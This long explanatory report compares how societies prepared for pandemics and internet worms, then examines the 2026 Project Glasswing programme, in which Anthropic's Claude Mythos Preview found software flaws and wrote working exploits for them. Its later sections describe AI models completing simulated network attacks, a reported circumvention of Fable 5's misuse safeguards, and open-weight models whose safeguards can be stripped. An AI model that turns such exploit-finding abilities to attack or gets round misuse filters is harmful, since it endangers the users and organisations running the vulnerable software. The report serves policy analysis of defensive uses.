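Watson and colleagues simulated an epidemic in each of 185 countries and territories. They fitted the model to the deaths that occurred, then ran it again without vaccines, assuming people mixed as much as they did in 2021. That assumption raises the estimate of how many deaths vaccines prevented. Many people went back to offices and restaurants because they had been vaccinated, and without vaccines they would probably have stayed at home more as deaths rose. Watson and colleagues did not adjust for this, because nobody can predict how governments and the public would have reacted.

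We can roughly check the estimate by looking at the total deaths it implies. The 18 million deaths that occurred plus the 19.8 million prevented make nearly 38 million, about 0.6% of the population of the countries in the model. If nobody died of a second infection, the virus would have had to kill at least one in every 170 people it infected, even if it infected everyone. The more dangerous delta variant makes that rate conceivable, but it is near the top of the range the evidence supports.

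Ioannidis and colleagues essentially took the number of vaccinated people in each age group, estimated how many would have died if infected, and multiplied that by the share of deaths a vaccine prevents. They did not simulate the virus's spread, so their estimate leaves out most of the benefit to people who avoided infection because others were vaccinated. In Watson and colleagues' model, that indirect benefit and less crowded hospitals together account for only about a fifth of the lives saved, so it cannot explain most of the gap. The estimated risk of death from infection matters more. Ioannidis has argued since 2020 that the virus kills a smaller share of those infected than most epidemiologists think, and a lower risk means fewer deaths for a vaccine to prevent.

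A third estimate casts some doubt on the low figure. CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* describes research on 141 countries that found almost as many lives saved in eight months as Ioannidis and colleagues found in nearly four years. The true total is probably well above 2.5 million and below 19.8 million. Even the lowest estimate, 1.4 million lives saved, is a large benefit for eleven months of work.

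Assessing the vaccines alone may also be slightly misleading, because their benefit depended partly on distancing. Atkeson and Kissler (2024) estimate that vaccination and changes in behaviour together saved close to 800,000 American lives by February 2024. Distancing without a vaccine would mostly have postponed infections, but the delay made the lag before vaccines arrived less deadly because it allowed many people to be vaccinated before they caught the virus.

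### Whether preparedness scores predicted results

If preparedness helped so much in the laboratory, better-prepared countries should have lost fewer people to COVID-19. In October 2019, a few weeks before the first known cases, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and ranked the United States first, Britain second and New Zealand 35th.

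By the end of 2020 the United States had recorded around 350,000 COVID-19 deaths and New Zealand about 25. Several groups of researchers compared countries' scores with their reported cases and deaths that year and found no sign that high-scoring countries did better. In some comparisons they did worse.

Those early comparisons had two large flaws. First, the risk of dying from COVID-19 rises steeply with age, and high-scoring countries tend to be rich and have older populations. Second, those countries count their dead more completely. WHO estimates that 40% of the world's deaths in 2020 went unregistered, so a country with few laboratories and a weak death registry could appear to have had few COVID-19 deaths.

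In 2023 a team that included Jennifer Nuzzo, who had helped create the index, tried to correct for both problems. They used estimates of excess deaths instead of reported deaths, and compared each country's total with the number expected for its age structure. After they also adjusted for income, countries with higher scores had fewer deaths than expected. The United States still did badly for a country at the top of the ranking.

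This does not quite settle the matter, because the team had an interest in the result and many of the excess-death figures for poorer countries come from models that estimate deaths partly from social and economic data. If these models are built on the assumption that countries with weak institutions lose more people, they will help to produce the pattern the team found. An analysis of 177 countries, published in 2022, had also adjusted for age and underreporting, and it found no clear link between the index and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust was a better predictor, with fewer infections in countries where people trusted the government and one another.

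This kind of index mostly measures whether a country has laboratories, plans and laws. It is less useful for predicting whether leaders will use them quickly or whether the public will cooperate. The United States had the highest score, but in February 2020 its Centers for Disease Control sent out test kits with a faulty component, and the country had very little testing for weeks.

Experience of earlier outbreaks may have prepared some governments better than planning did. SARS killed dozens of people in Taiwan, which afterwards reorganised its epidemic command and quarantine system. MERS killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, and the government then changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests in an emergency before full approval. In 2020 Taiwan recorded seven COVID-19 deaths and South Korea about 900. New Zealand also succeeded, despite having almost no experience of SARS.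 It relied on closing its borders early, which is easier for remote islands.

### What governments built and dismantled

COVID-19 was a warning to every country, and the reaction has been mixed. In 2021 the G7 governments backed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. In 2020 that would have meant a vaccine in April. Reaching the target depends on developing and partly testing prototype vaccines for each family of dangerous viruses in advance, as the MERS work had partly done for COVID-19. To shorten the delay before vaccine development begins, WHO's surveillance centre wants every country to be able to detect and understand a new threat within 24 hours of its appearance by 2030 (WHO, 2026).

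On 20 May 2025 WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding, though it is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign it until they have agreed on an annex about sharing pathogens and benefits, and sixty of them must then ratify it. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to set aside 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments for WHO to distribute in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. This exchange responds to poorer countries' complaint that they supply the samples but then have to wait for vaccines.

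Governments had planned to finish the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex by May 2026. After they missed that date, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) told them that the world "must finish what it started". Their target is now May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates in September 2026 were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and which laboratories and sequence databases should take part. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes, but one of the agreement's original architects disagreed (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026).

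The United States, which paid for much of the work behind the COVID-19 vaccines, has moved the other way. In August 2025 its health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against infections of the upper airways. They do prevent infection less well than severe illness, but they saved most of the lives counted above by preventing severe illness. Other vaccine technologies remain, and some may protect for longer, but none has yet gone as quickly as mRNA from a published sequence to a vaccine authorised on the results of a large final trial. Russia registered Sputnik V, which is not an mRNA vaccine, in August 2020, but before any such trial. The United States also left WHO in January 2026.

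### Ebola in 2026

By early July 2026, a cross-border hantavirus outbreak was officially over, while Ebola was still spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to Global Issues' *Taking the world's temperature* (2026). The Ebola outbreak was caused by Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the virus behind most earlier Ebola epidemics. Scientists had known of Bundibugyo since 2007, but its previous outbreaks were small, and the main licensed Ebola vaccine targets the more common virus.

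WHO's bulletin series *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 2,124 confirmed cases in the country by 15 July and 5,794 by 26 August, when WHO warned that delays in recognising patients were giving the virus more chances to spread. By 17 November the count was 11,613, with 5,678 deaths. New cases averaged about 87 a day from mid-July to late August and about 70 a day after that, so the epidemic had stopped accelerating but was far from over.

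People with Ebola rarely infect others before they have symptoms, so by Fraser and colleagues' condition, isolation should be able to stop it, as it stopped SARS. Uganda reported no new cases between 21 June and mid-July, and by mid-November Kenya and Nigeria had started the 42-day countdown to declaring their outbreaks over. In Congo, however, many patients were never isolated. WHO reports that 452 of the 720 deaths in the three weeks before 17 November happened outside treatment centres. Those patients could infect their families throughout their illness, so the share of transmission before isolation, which is the *θ* that matters in practice, was high even though patients usually have symptoms before they infect anyone. WHO called growing insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response, and in its updated recommendations (2026) it asked for better security and faster research.

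WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026) announced the first test, during an outbreak, of vaccines designed for Bundibugyo virus. The trial uses ring vaccination, which offers the vaccine to patients' contacts who are at high risk of infection (allAfrica, *Strain-Specific Ebola Vaccines to Be Trialled in DR Congo, WHO Announces*, 2026). Staff in the city of Bunia gave the first participants a new vaccine on 30 November (PBS News, *A new vaccine being tested in Congo aims to halt the spread*, 2026). By then the outbreak was more than six months old and had killed over 6,000 people. By comparison, the first volunteer received a COVID-19 vaccine in 2020, 65 days after scientists published the sequence of a virus that had been unknown three months earlier.

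## Internet worms: how computer security was built after the attacks

A computer worm can spread far faster than any disease. Early in 2020, COVID-19 cases doubled every two or three days. In January 2003, a worm called Slammer doubled the number of computers it had infected every 8.5 seconds.

Eugene Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* defines a worm as a program that can run independently and send fully working copies of itself to other machines. A virus, in the strict sense, attaches itself to another program and does nothing until someone runs that program. A worm can spread without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. It uses an exploit, which is a working method of attacking a software flaw, known as a vulnerability. Each new copy then looks for more computers with the same flaw. Restarting a computer removed some worms, but it could be reinfected minutes later unless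 its owner installed a patch, an update that removes the flaw.

| Worm | Date | Patch available beforehand | Computers infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | 2 November 1988 | No | 1,000 to 6,000 |
| Code Red | 19 July 2001 | 23 days | More than 359,000 |
| Slammer | 25 January 2003 | About six months | At least 75,000 |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | 59 days | More than 200,000 |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 105 days, but it did not stop every route | No reliable count |

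### The Morris worm and the first response team

In 1988 the internet linked about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities and research laboratories. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm on the evening of 2 November, and by early morning it had reached thousands of computers. It destroyed no files, but it copied itself so many times that machines slowed down or stopped. GAO (1989), a report by the auditing office of the US Congress, found that the usual figure of 6,000 infected computers was extrapolated from MIT, where the worm infected about a tenth of the machines. A Harvard researcher estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 computers were infected and that losses were between $100,000 and $10 million.

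University programmers analyzed the worm and published patches within about a day, and most sites were clear of it by Friday evening, two days after the attack began. Poor communication slowed the response. People who found the worm did not know whom to tell, and many sites disconnected from the internet to protect themselves, which also cut them off from the patches. A warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, according to Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security*.

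Two officials at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wrote a memo proposing a permanent response team. On 14 November DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and they agreed to start one in Pittsburgh (Claims Journal, 2015). DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team, now the CERT Coordination Center, on 6 December, less than five weeks after the attack. Others copied it, and by 1991 the National Academies' *Computers at Risk* listed several teams offering help around the clock. Communications of the ACM later counted 313 teams in 68 countries.

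The Morris worm was a fairly harmless warning that quickly led to the creation of CERT, but it did much less to improve software. More than a month after the attack, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied patches for the flaws the worm had used. Fifteen years later, Spafford wrote that the same kinds of flaw were still common and that the internet had in some ways become easier to infect. The Morris worm could run on only two families of computer, which limited it to at most a tenth of the internet. By 2003, a large share of computers ran the same Microsoft software, and most of their owners had no technical training. Spafford also doubted that CERT helped much in an outbreak, since it often published news of a flaw weeks or months after specialist mailing lists had.

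### Code Red and the patch that people did not install

On 18 June 2001 a security company announced a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, and Microsoft released a patch on 26 June. The most damaging version of the Code Red worm began to spread on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy counted the infected computers by monitoring a large block of unused internet addresses. A machine that repeatedly tried to contact those addresses was almost certainly looking for computers to infect. They cite an estimate that recovering from Code Red and its successors cost $2.6 billion, though such totals rest on rough guesses about the value of lost working time.

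Code Red's author had programmed it to stop spreading late in each month and start again on the first of the next, so security experts knew it would return on 1 August. Newspapers and television covered the coming attack heavily. Moore and colleagues tested a random sample of 10,000 of the infected machines each day to see how many now had the patch. In the last week of July, that number rose by only about 1.5% a day. The worm returned on schedule and infected about 275,000 machines by midnight. The patched share doubled only after that, from 32% to 64%.

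Before 1 August 2001, the owners of these machines had a free fix and a correct forecast of when the second attack would come, but most of them still waited for the attack before applying the fix. The difficulty of prediction, which Wildavsky stressed, therefore cannot explain this delay.

Many users probably did not know that the forecast applied to them. The number of infected machines rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell as people went home. Real web servers run day and night, so Moore and colleagues suspected that these were office computers whose users did not know they were running web server software. Warnings also spread poorly between languages. By 14 August, about two-thirds of the infected machines the researchers could check in Britain had the patch, compared with 13% in China.

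### Ten minutes in January 2003

Slammer attacked a flaw in Microsoft's database software, for which the company had released a patch the previous July. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Slammer carried no instructions to damage anything, but it produced so much traffic that airlines cancelled flights and cash machines stopped working.

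Within an hour, many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic, a fast response by human standards. The traffic was easy to recognise and used a channel that few other programs needed. Blocking it relieved the congestion but protected almost no computers, because the worm had already infected nearly all the machines it could.

A worm that starts on one computer has to double about 16 times to reach 75,000. At Slammer's initial pace that takes a little over two minutes, though in practice Slammer slowed down as it clogged the networks it was using. Code Red doubled about every 37 minutes and needed just over 18 doublings, or a little more than 11 hours. If defenders take an hour to respond, a worm as slow as Code Red grows about threefold in that time, whereas Slammer had finished spreading in less than an hour.

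Installing a patch beforehand protects the patched machine completely and slows the worm's spread to others. *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, models worms like Code Red with a growth rate proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, because each copy takes longer to find a new victim when there are fewer of them. If half of Slammer's potential victims had installed the patch in 2002, the same calculation would give a doubling time of 17 seconds. The patching would have halved the number of infections, but the worm would still have spread too fast for anyone else to react.

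*Internet Quarantine* used simulations to test whether networks could block a worm automatically. A defence had to react within minutes and cover nearly every path across the internet, and some possible worms spread too fast even for that. Designing the defence for an average outbreak would not have been enough. After four hours, a simulated worm like Code Red had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but more than 80% in the worst 5% of runs, because it had by chance found a few vulnerable machines early.

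In 2002, before Slammer appeared, three of the researchers who later measured it published a paper arguing that a worm could take over much of the internet in about fifteen minutes. Bradner (2003) recalls that they met with some scepticism.

### What companies changed

Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) traces the company's change of priorities to Code Red and two other attacks in 2000 and 2001. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates wrote to all employees that the company had won customers by adding features, but that when features and security conflicted, "we need to choose security". The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo and pointed out that a change to Microsoft's email program, which Gates had praised as an example of good practice, had come only after years of public humiliation. But Olavsrud's *Microsoft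 Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* (2002) reported that more than 8,500 engineers stopped their other work for two months to search the Windows code for security problems, at a cost of over $100 million.

Slammer struck a year after the memo, through a Microsoft product that predated it. Customers keep using old software for years after a company changes its priorities.

The most useful changes were probably those that required no action from users. A firewall blocks incoming connections that the computer has not requested, which stops many worms even when the software behind it has an unknown flaw. Windows XP already had a firewall, but most people never switched it on. Directions on Microsoft (2004) describes Gates demonstrating an improved version, and an update in August 2004 turned the firewall on by default. Patches could not have protected a new computer in the same way. In a 2006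 exchange between network operators, one guessed that an ordinary Windows XP machine was infected within two to five minutes of going online, too soon to download the patches (Thomas (2006), in *and here are some answers*).

Gates's memo also called for customers to receive patches automatically. Moore and colleagues had found this hard to imagine. Most machines that caught Code Red had taken sixteen days to get the patch, and a central system for updating hundreds of thousands of organisations would have needed more trust than existed at the time. Microsoft began releasing patches on a fixed monthly schedule in 2003, and over the next decade automatic installation became normal on home computers and phones. Large organisations still often delay patches to check that they will not break anything.

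Other changes reduced the number of flaws. Microsoft required its developers to carry out a set of security checks. It also began paying outsiders who reported flaws, and had paid them more than $40 million by 2022. Developers increasingly used fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs and record which ones make it crash. By 2025, Google's free fuzzing service had helped volunteers and companies fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software.

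Companies adopted nearly all of these measures in reaction to attacks, but most of them work by being in place before the next one. A firewall that is already on can block a worm without anyone having to respond faster than the worm spreads.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

Fast worms became rarer after 2004, although one called Conficker infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008. In April 2017, an unknown group published an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in March, but two serious worms that used the exploit still appeared within seven weeks of each other.

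WannaCry was ransomware, which makes a victim's files unreadable and demands payment to restore them. It disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Britain's National Audit Office found that every infected health organisation it examined had been running Windows without the patch or in a version that Microsoft no longer supported. Unlike in earlier outbreaks, a human response helped while the worm was still spreading. The worm's code checked whether a certain web address existed. On the first afternoon, a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered the address to study the worm, not knowing that this would make new copies shut down. A worm as fast as Slammer would have spread before he could discover this.

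The US and British governments attribute NotPetya to Russian military hackers attacking Ukraine. The patch gave only partial protection, because the worm could also reach patched computers from unpatched ones on the same company network. It first entered companies through the update system for Ukrainian accounting software, which normally delivered fixes. NotPetya made data permanently unreadable at firms far from Ukraine, and the White House put the total damage at $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, partly because a power cut in Ghana had kept one copy of an essential database offline during the attack.

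### Whether society absorbed the worms

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan use this history to argue that society can cope with new kinds of computer attack, including those that use AI, without tight limits on access to the technology. Defenders stopped worms by improving browsers and operating systems, testing software automatically, paying for reports of flaws and getting better at patching, rather than by restricting access to computers or the internet. Fuzzers and similar tools have for years found flaws on a scale that no human could match. Attackers could download these tools as freely as anyone else, but defenders had deeper access to the systems being tested and benefited more.

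Kapoor and Narayanan concede that these transitions were "not smooth or painless". For a while attackers had a large advantage, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan think it plausible that government intervention would have reduced the harm.

Their account holds up well when measured by economic losses. Even the White House's figure for NotPetya is only about 0.01% of the world's output in 2017, and businesses kept moving online throughout. Their claim about restrictions needs a little qualification, because governments left access to computers open but punished misuse. A US court convicted Morris of a felony. Access to the NSA's exploit was also restricted, and that case can be used to argue for or against restrictions. The agency had reportedly kept the exploit secret for more than five years, during which nobody is known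 to have built a worm with it, but WannaCry appeared four weeks after the leak.

Ransomware fits less well with the idea that society has absorbed the danger. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about $1.1 billion in ransom payments in 2023 and about $800 million in 2024, and the payments are only part of the cost. In most of these attacks, criminals break into one organisation at a time, often a hospital, school or local government, rather than releasing a worm. A few large companies could protect hundreds of millions of people from worms by changing one product, but such changes help a hospital with old equipment and no security staff much less. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list hospitals, schools and power grids among the systems that still need better defences.

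No worm has killed large numbers of people. Researchers who compared English hospital records found no measurable rise in deaths during the WannaCry attack. But ransomware has probably killed some patients. Economists at the University of Minnesota and their colleagues estimated that ransomware attacks on US hospitals led to the deaths of 42 to 67 older or disabled patients in the Medicare insurance programme between 2016 and 2021.

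The death toll has been low partly because of the defences and partly because of the attackers' choices. Nicholas Weaver, who helped measure Slammer, told SpaceDaily that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines, and experts told GAO much the same about the Morris worm. Defenders have never faced a worm as fast as Slammer whose author wanted to do as much damage as possible. NotPetya came closest, and its victims recovered because companies can replace computers and restore data from backups. Engineers could also repair a power grid or hospital equipment that a worm had shut down, but people might die if the repairs took too long.

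## AI-found software flaws in 2026: a test of giving defenders a head start

Attackers could download the fuzzers of the 2010s as soon as defenders could. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, tried giving defenders a much better tool first. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find unknown software flaws and write working exploits for them with little human help. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, offered it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable.

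Anthropic predicted that AI would soon make attacks easy for almost anyone, and it launched Glasswing before this had happened on a large scale. Acting this early is rare in the history of computer security. The prediction was easier than most, because the company already had the dangerous tool and could test it.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would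 take a human expert about 20 hours. It was the first model to complete every step, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, though nobody was defending the network.

### Who had access, and for how long

The twelve launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic. Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 organisations that it did not name. Firms controlled from China or Russia could not join, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models.

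| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Launch partners are already using Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing |
| 23 April | OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5, whose public version restricts high-risk security work |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic disables both models after a US government order |
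| 6 October | Anthropic opens three levels of access for vetted security professionals |
| November | Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro |

How long the head start lasted depends on which rival model counts as comparable. GPT-5.5 arrived about two weeks after the launch, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. GPT-5.5 was somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview. In an academic test on 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120.

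Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. A week later it launched Fable 5, relying on filters and monitoring to limit misuse. The US government issued an order three days after the launch, Burns reports in *US export control directive forces Anthropic to disable Fable 5*. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by disabling the models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials seemed to believe that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models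 could also find.

Whether or not the order was justified, it showed that a developer can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers within hours. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded its parameters, because they can run and modify it themselves, remove its safeguards and share copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, therefore treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. It found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on security tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated a similar gap for the research group Epoch AI.

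The gap closed on roughly that schedule. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the Chinese model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, although neither model completed the hardest one. If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, which seems likely, defenders had about seven months between the launch of Glasswing and the first comparable open-weight model. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this kind of interval an "adaptation buffer", meaning the time between a capability's first appearance in leading models and its wide availability.

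### Comparing firms with and without access

The most careful evaluation so far is *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* by the economist Thomas Mosk (2026). It uses the international register of software flaws, which gives each publicly disclosed flaw a CVE number (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a date and a list of affected products. The data cover all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws in Chinese products that appear only in China's national database. Two catalogues, one from the US government and one from the security company VulnCheck, record which flaws attackers are known to have exploited.

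Mosk compared 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms over the six months before and after the launch. The Chinese firms, such as Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda, were ineligible for access throughout, whereas many Western firms might have gained it in June. Adding nine Russian firms, which were also ineligible, barely changed the results because they had only ten disclosed flaws between them.

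The method, called difference-in-differences, asks how much more one group changed than the other. In simplified form, the equation is:

log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × access

Here *N* is the number of flaws disclosed in one firm's products in one month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft's size, and the month effect accounts for anything that affected all firms at once. Access is 1 for a firm that has Mythos Preview and 0 otherwise. Mosk estimated *β* at 0.784. Since *e*^0.784 is about 2.19, disclosures at the Glasswing firms rose by nearly 120% relative to the Chinese firms. The Glasswing firms had averaged 29 disclosures a month each before the launch, so this meant about 36 more a month per firm.

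The estimate is right only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. Mosk found no significant divergence in the months before the partners got access, and no effect when he pretended the launch had happened a year earlier. The estimate was still roughly a doubling when he left out any single Glasswing firm. Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch than before, which suggests that a crackdown on disclosure in China after April did not exaggerate the effect.

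A comparison with 26 large firms outside China gives a much smaller and statistically less certain increase of about 40%. The increase is smaller partly because this comparison ends in May, before the June expansion, and the effect grew over the summer. Some of the 26 firms may also have been among the unnamed organisations that had Mythos Preview from the start. But Western firms could also use GPT-5.5 and other strong public models that Chinese firms could not. GPT-5.5 came out so soon after the launch that its effect is hard to separate from that of Mythos Preview in the Chinese comparison. The 120% may therefore partly reflect the advantage of American AI tools in general.

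Either way, the extra flaws seem to have been new and worth fixing. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. Flaws that require understanding what the software is meant to do, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as those an automatic test can confirm. The average Glasswing firm went from publishing about 4 flaws a month found by its own staff to publishing 32. The typical wait between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which would not have happened if firms had simply released a backlog of old reports.

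Independent researchers, who earn rewards by reporting flaws in other people's software, had no access to Mythos Preview. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' products reported 57% fewer flaws in those products and about two and a half times as many in the products of other non-Chinese firms. Some of the decline may have begun earlier, since the monthly figures were already falling slowly in 2025. If the shift is real, firms outside the programme also benefited somewhat from it.

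### Whether attackers used the extra flaws

Publishing a flaw helps attackers as well as defenders, because many users are slow to install the fix. A surge of disclosures could therefore have caused a surge of attacks, but Mosk found no sign of one. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of flaws that attackers exploited, with the Glasswing firms' earlier share in brackets.

| Share of flaws exploited | Relative to Chinese firms | Relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms |
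|---|---|---|
| Within one month of publication | −0.92 (1.4%) | −0.61 (1.6%), not significant |
| Within three months | −0.78 (1.7%), not significant | −1.24 (1.9%) |
| Already exploited when published | −0.85 (1.2%) | −0.87 (1.4%) |

The share of flaws exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. The Glasswing firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. If attackers exploit 6 flaws and firms publish 800 instead of 400, the share drops from 1.5% to 0.75% although nobody is any safer. The share almost has to fall when a model searches code, because the model mostly finds flaws that no attacker is using, whereas defenders discover many exploited flaws by investigating an attack.

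Mosk acknowledges this and calls the fall in the share suggestive. The stable number is better evidence, but it is also imprecise because exploitation is rare. The data rule out a doubling of attacks on the Glasswing firms, but not a moderate rise or fall. The Chinese comparison is especially weak. In the main window, attackers are known to have exploited only eight flaws in Chinese products within three months of publication, partly because researchers detect such attacks late.

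So we can have some confidence that the extra disclosures did not cause a large wave of attacks within a few months. We don't yet know whether Glasswing prevented attacks. Without the repairs, attackers might have used the flaws in 2027, or never. Before the launch, attackers had probably already prepared most of the exploits they used between April and September, so any benefit would show up later. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the fixes.

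### 37,966 findings and 217 fixes

VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, is much harsher. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records, of which only 217 are marked as fixed. VulnCheck could attribute 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026, and attackers had exploited only two of them. VulnCheck's author suspected from the start that Glasswing might be an overhyped marketing campaign.

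These records cover a different activity from the one Mosk studied. Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic used its models to search for flaws in open-source software, which anyone may use and modify and which volunteers often maintain. The records exclude the partners' repairs to their own products. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. The makers of the Firefox browser had fixed 271 flaws in a single version while testing the model. VulnCheck's figures therefore cannot show that Glasswing failed as a whole, but they do raise the question of what happened to open-source software, on which most commercial products also depend.

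The dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) tracks this work shows where the findings went. The counts are for 2 November.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

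There have been 629 patches for 5,087 reports, or about 12%. This is a fairer measure of how maintainers respond than dividing 217 by 37,966, because most of the 37,966 are candidates that nobody has reported to a maintainer.

The 629 and the 217 both come from Anthropic. The 629 is the number of patches on its dashboard, and the 217 is the number of entries marked as fixed in a separate ledger, where Anthropic posts a coded fingerprint of each finding and reveals the details later. VulnCheck describes the ledger as updated in infrequent batches, and it seems to lag well behind the dashboard. Between early September and early November, the dashboard's count rose from 421 to 629, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes, a figure VulnCheck emphasizes. Even 629 is probably somewhat too low, since some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it.

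Some of VulnCheck's other criticisms are stronger. It had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw, and ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months. If the other finder is a researcher, users may get the fix sooner, but it could also be an attacker. VulnCheck also doubts that 94% of the reviewed findings are real in a useful sense. Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for instance because the affected code rarely runs. In October it began offering maintainers a scanning service that leaves more of the checking to them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, confirmed 6 of its 34 published reports as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and rejected 19.

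### Repair at the speed of people

Even by Anthropic's own figures, patching fell further behind reporting during the head start. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had patched 97. By 2 November, the number of reported flaws without a known patch had grown from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Between those dates, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers produced about three patches. At the slightly faster pace of September and October, maintainers would need more than three years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived. Some of the reports are duplicates or mistakes, but maintainers still have to read them to find that out.

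The delays begin before a maintainer hears of a flaw. Someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits how fast flaws are disclosed. In its May update, the company said that several maintainers were badly short of time and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Many were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-generated reports from other people. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch.

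Companies fixed flaws in their own code much faster. In three weeks, business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They had paid staff and could change the software without asking anyone else. Mosk also found that established vendors did not slow down. For flaws reported by one large outside programme, the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Suppliers of the Linux operating system still typically shipped fixes within a day of publication.

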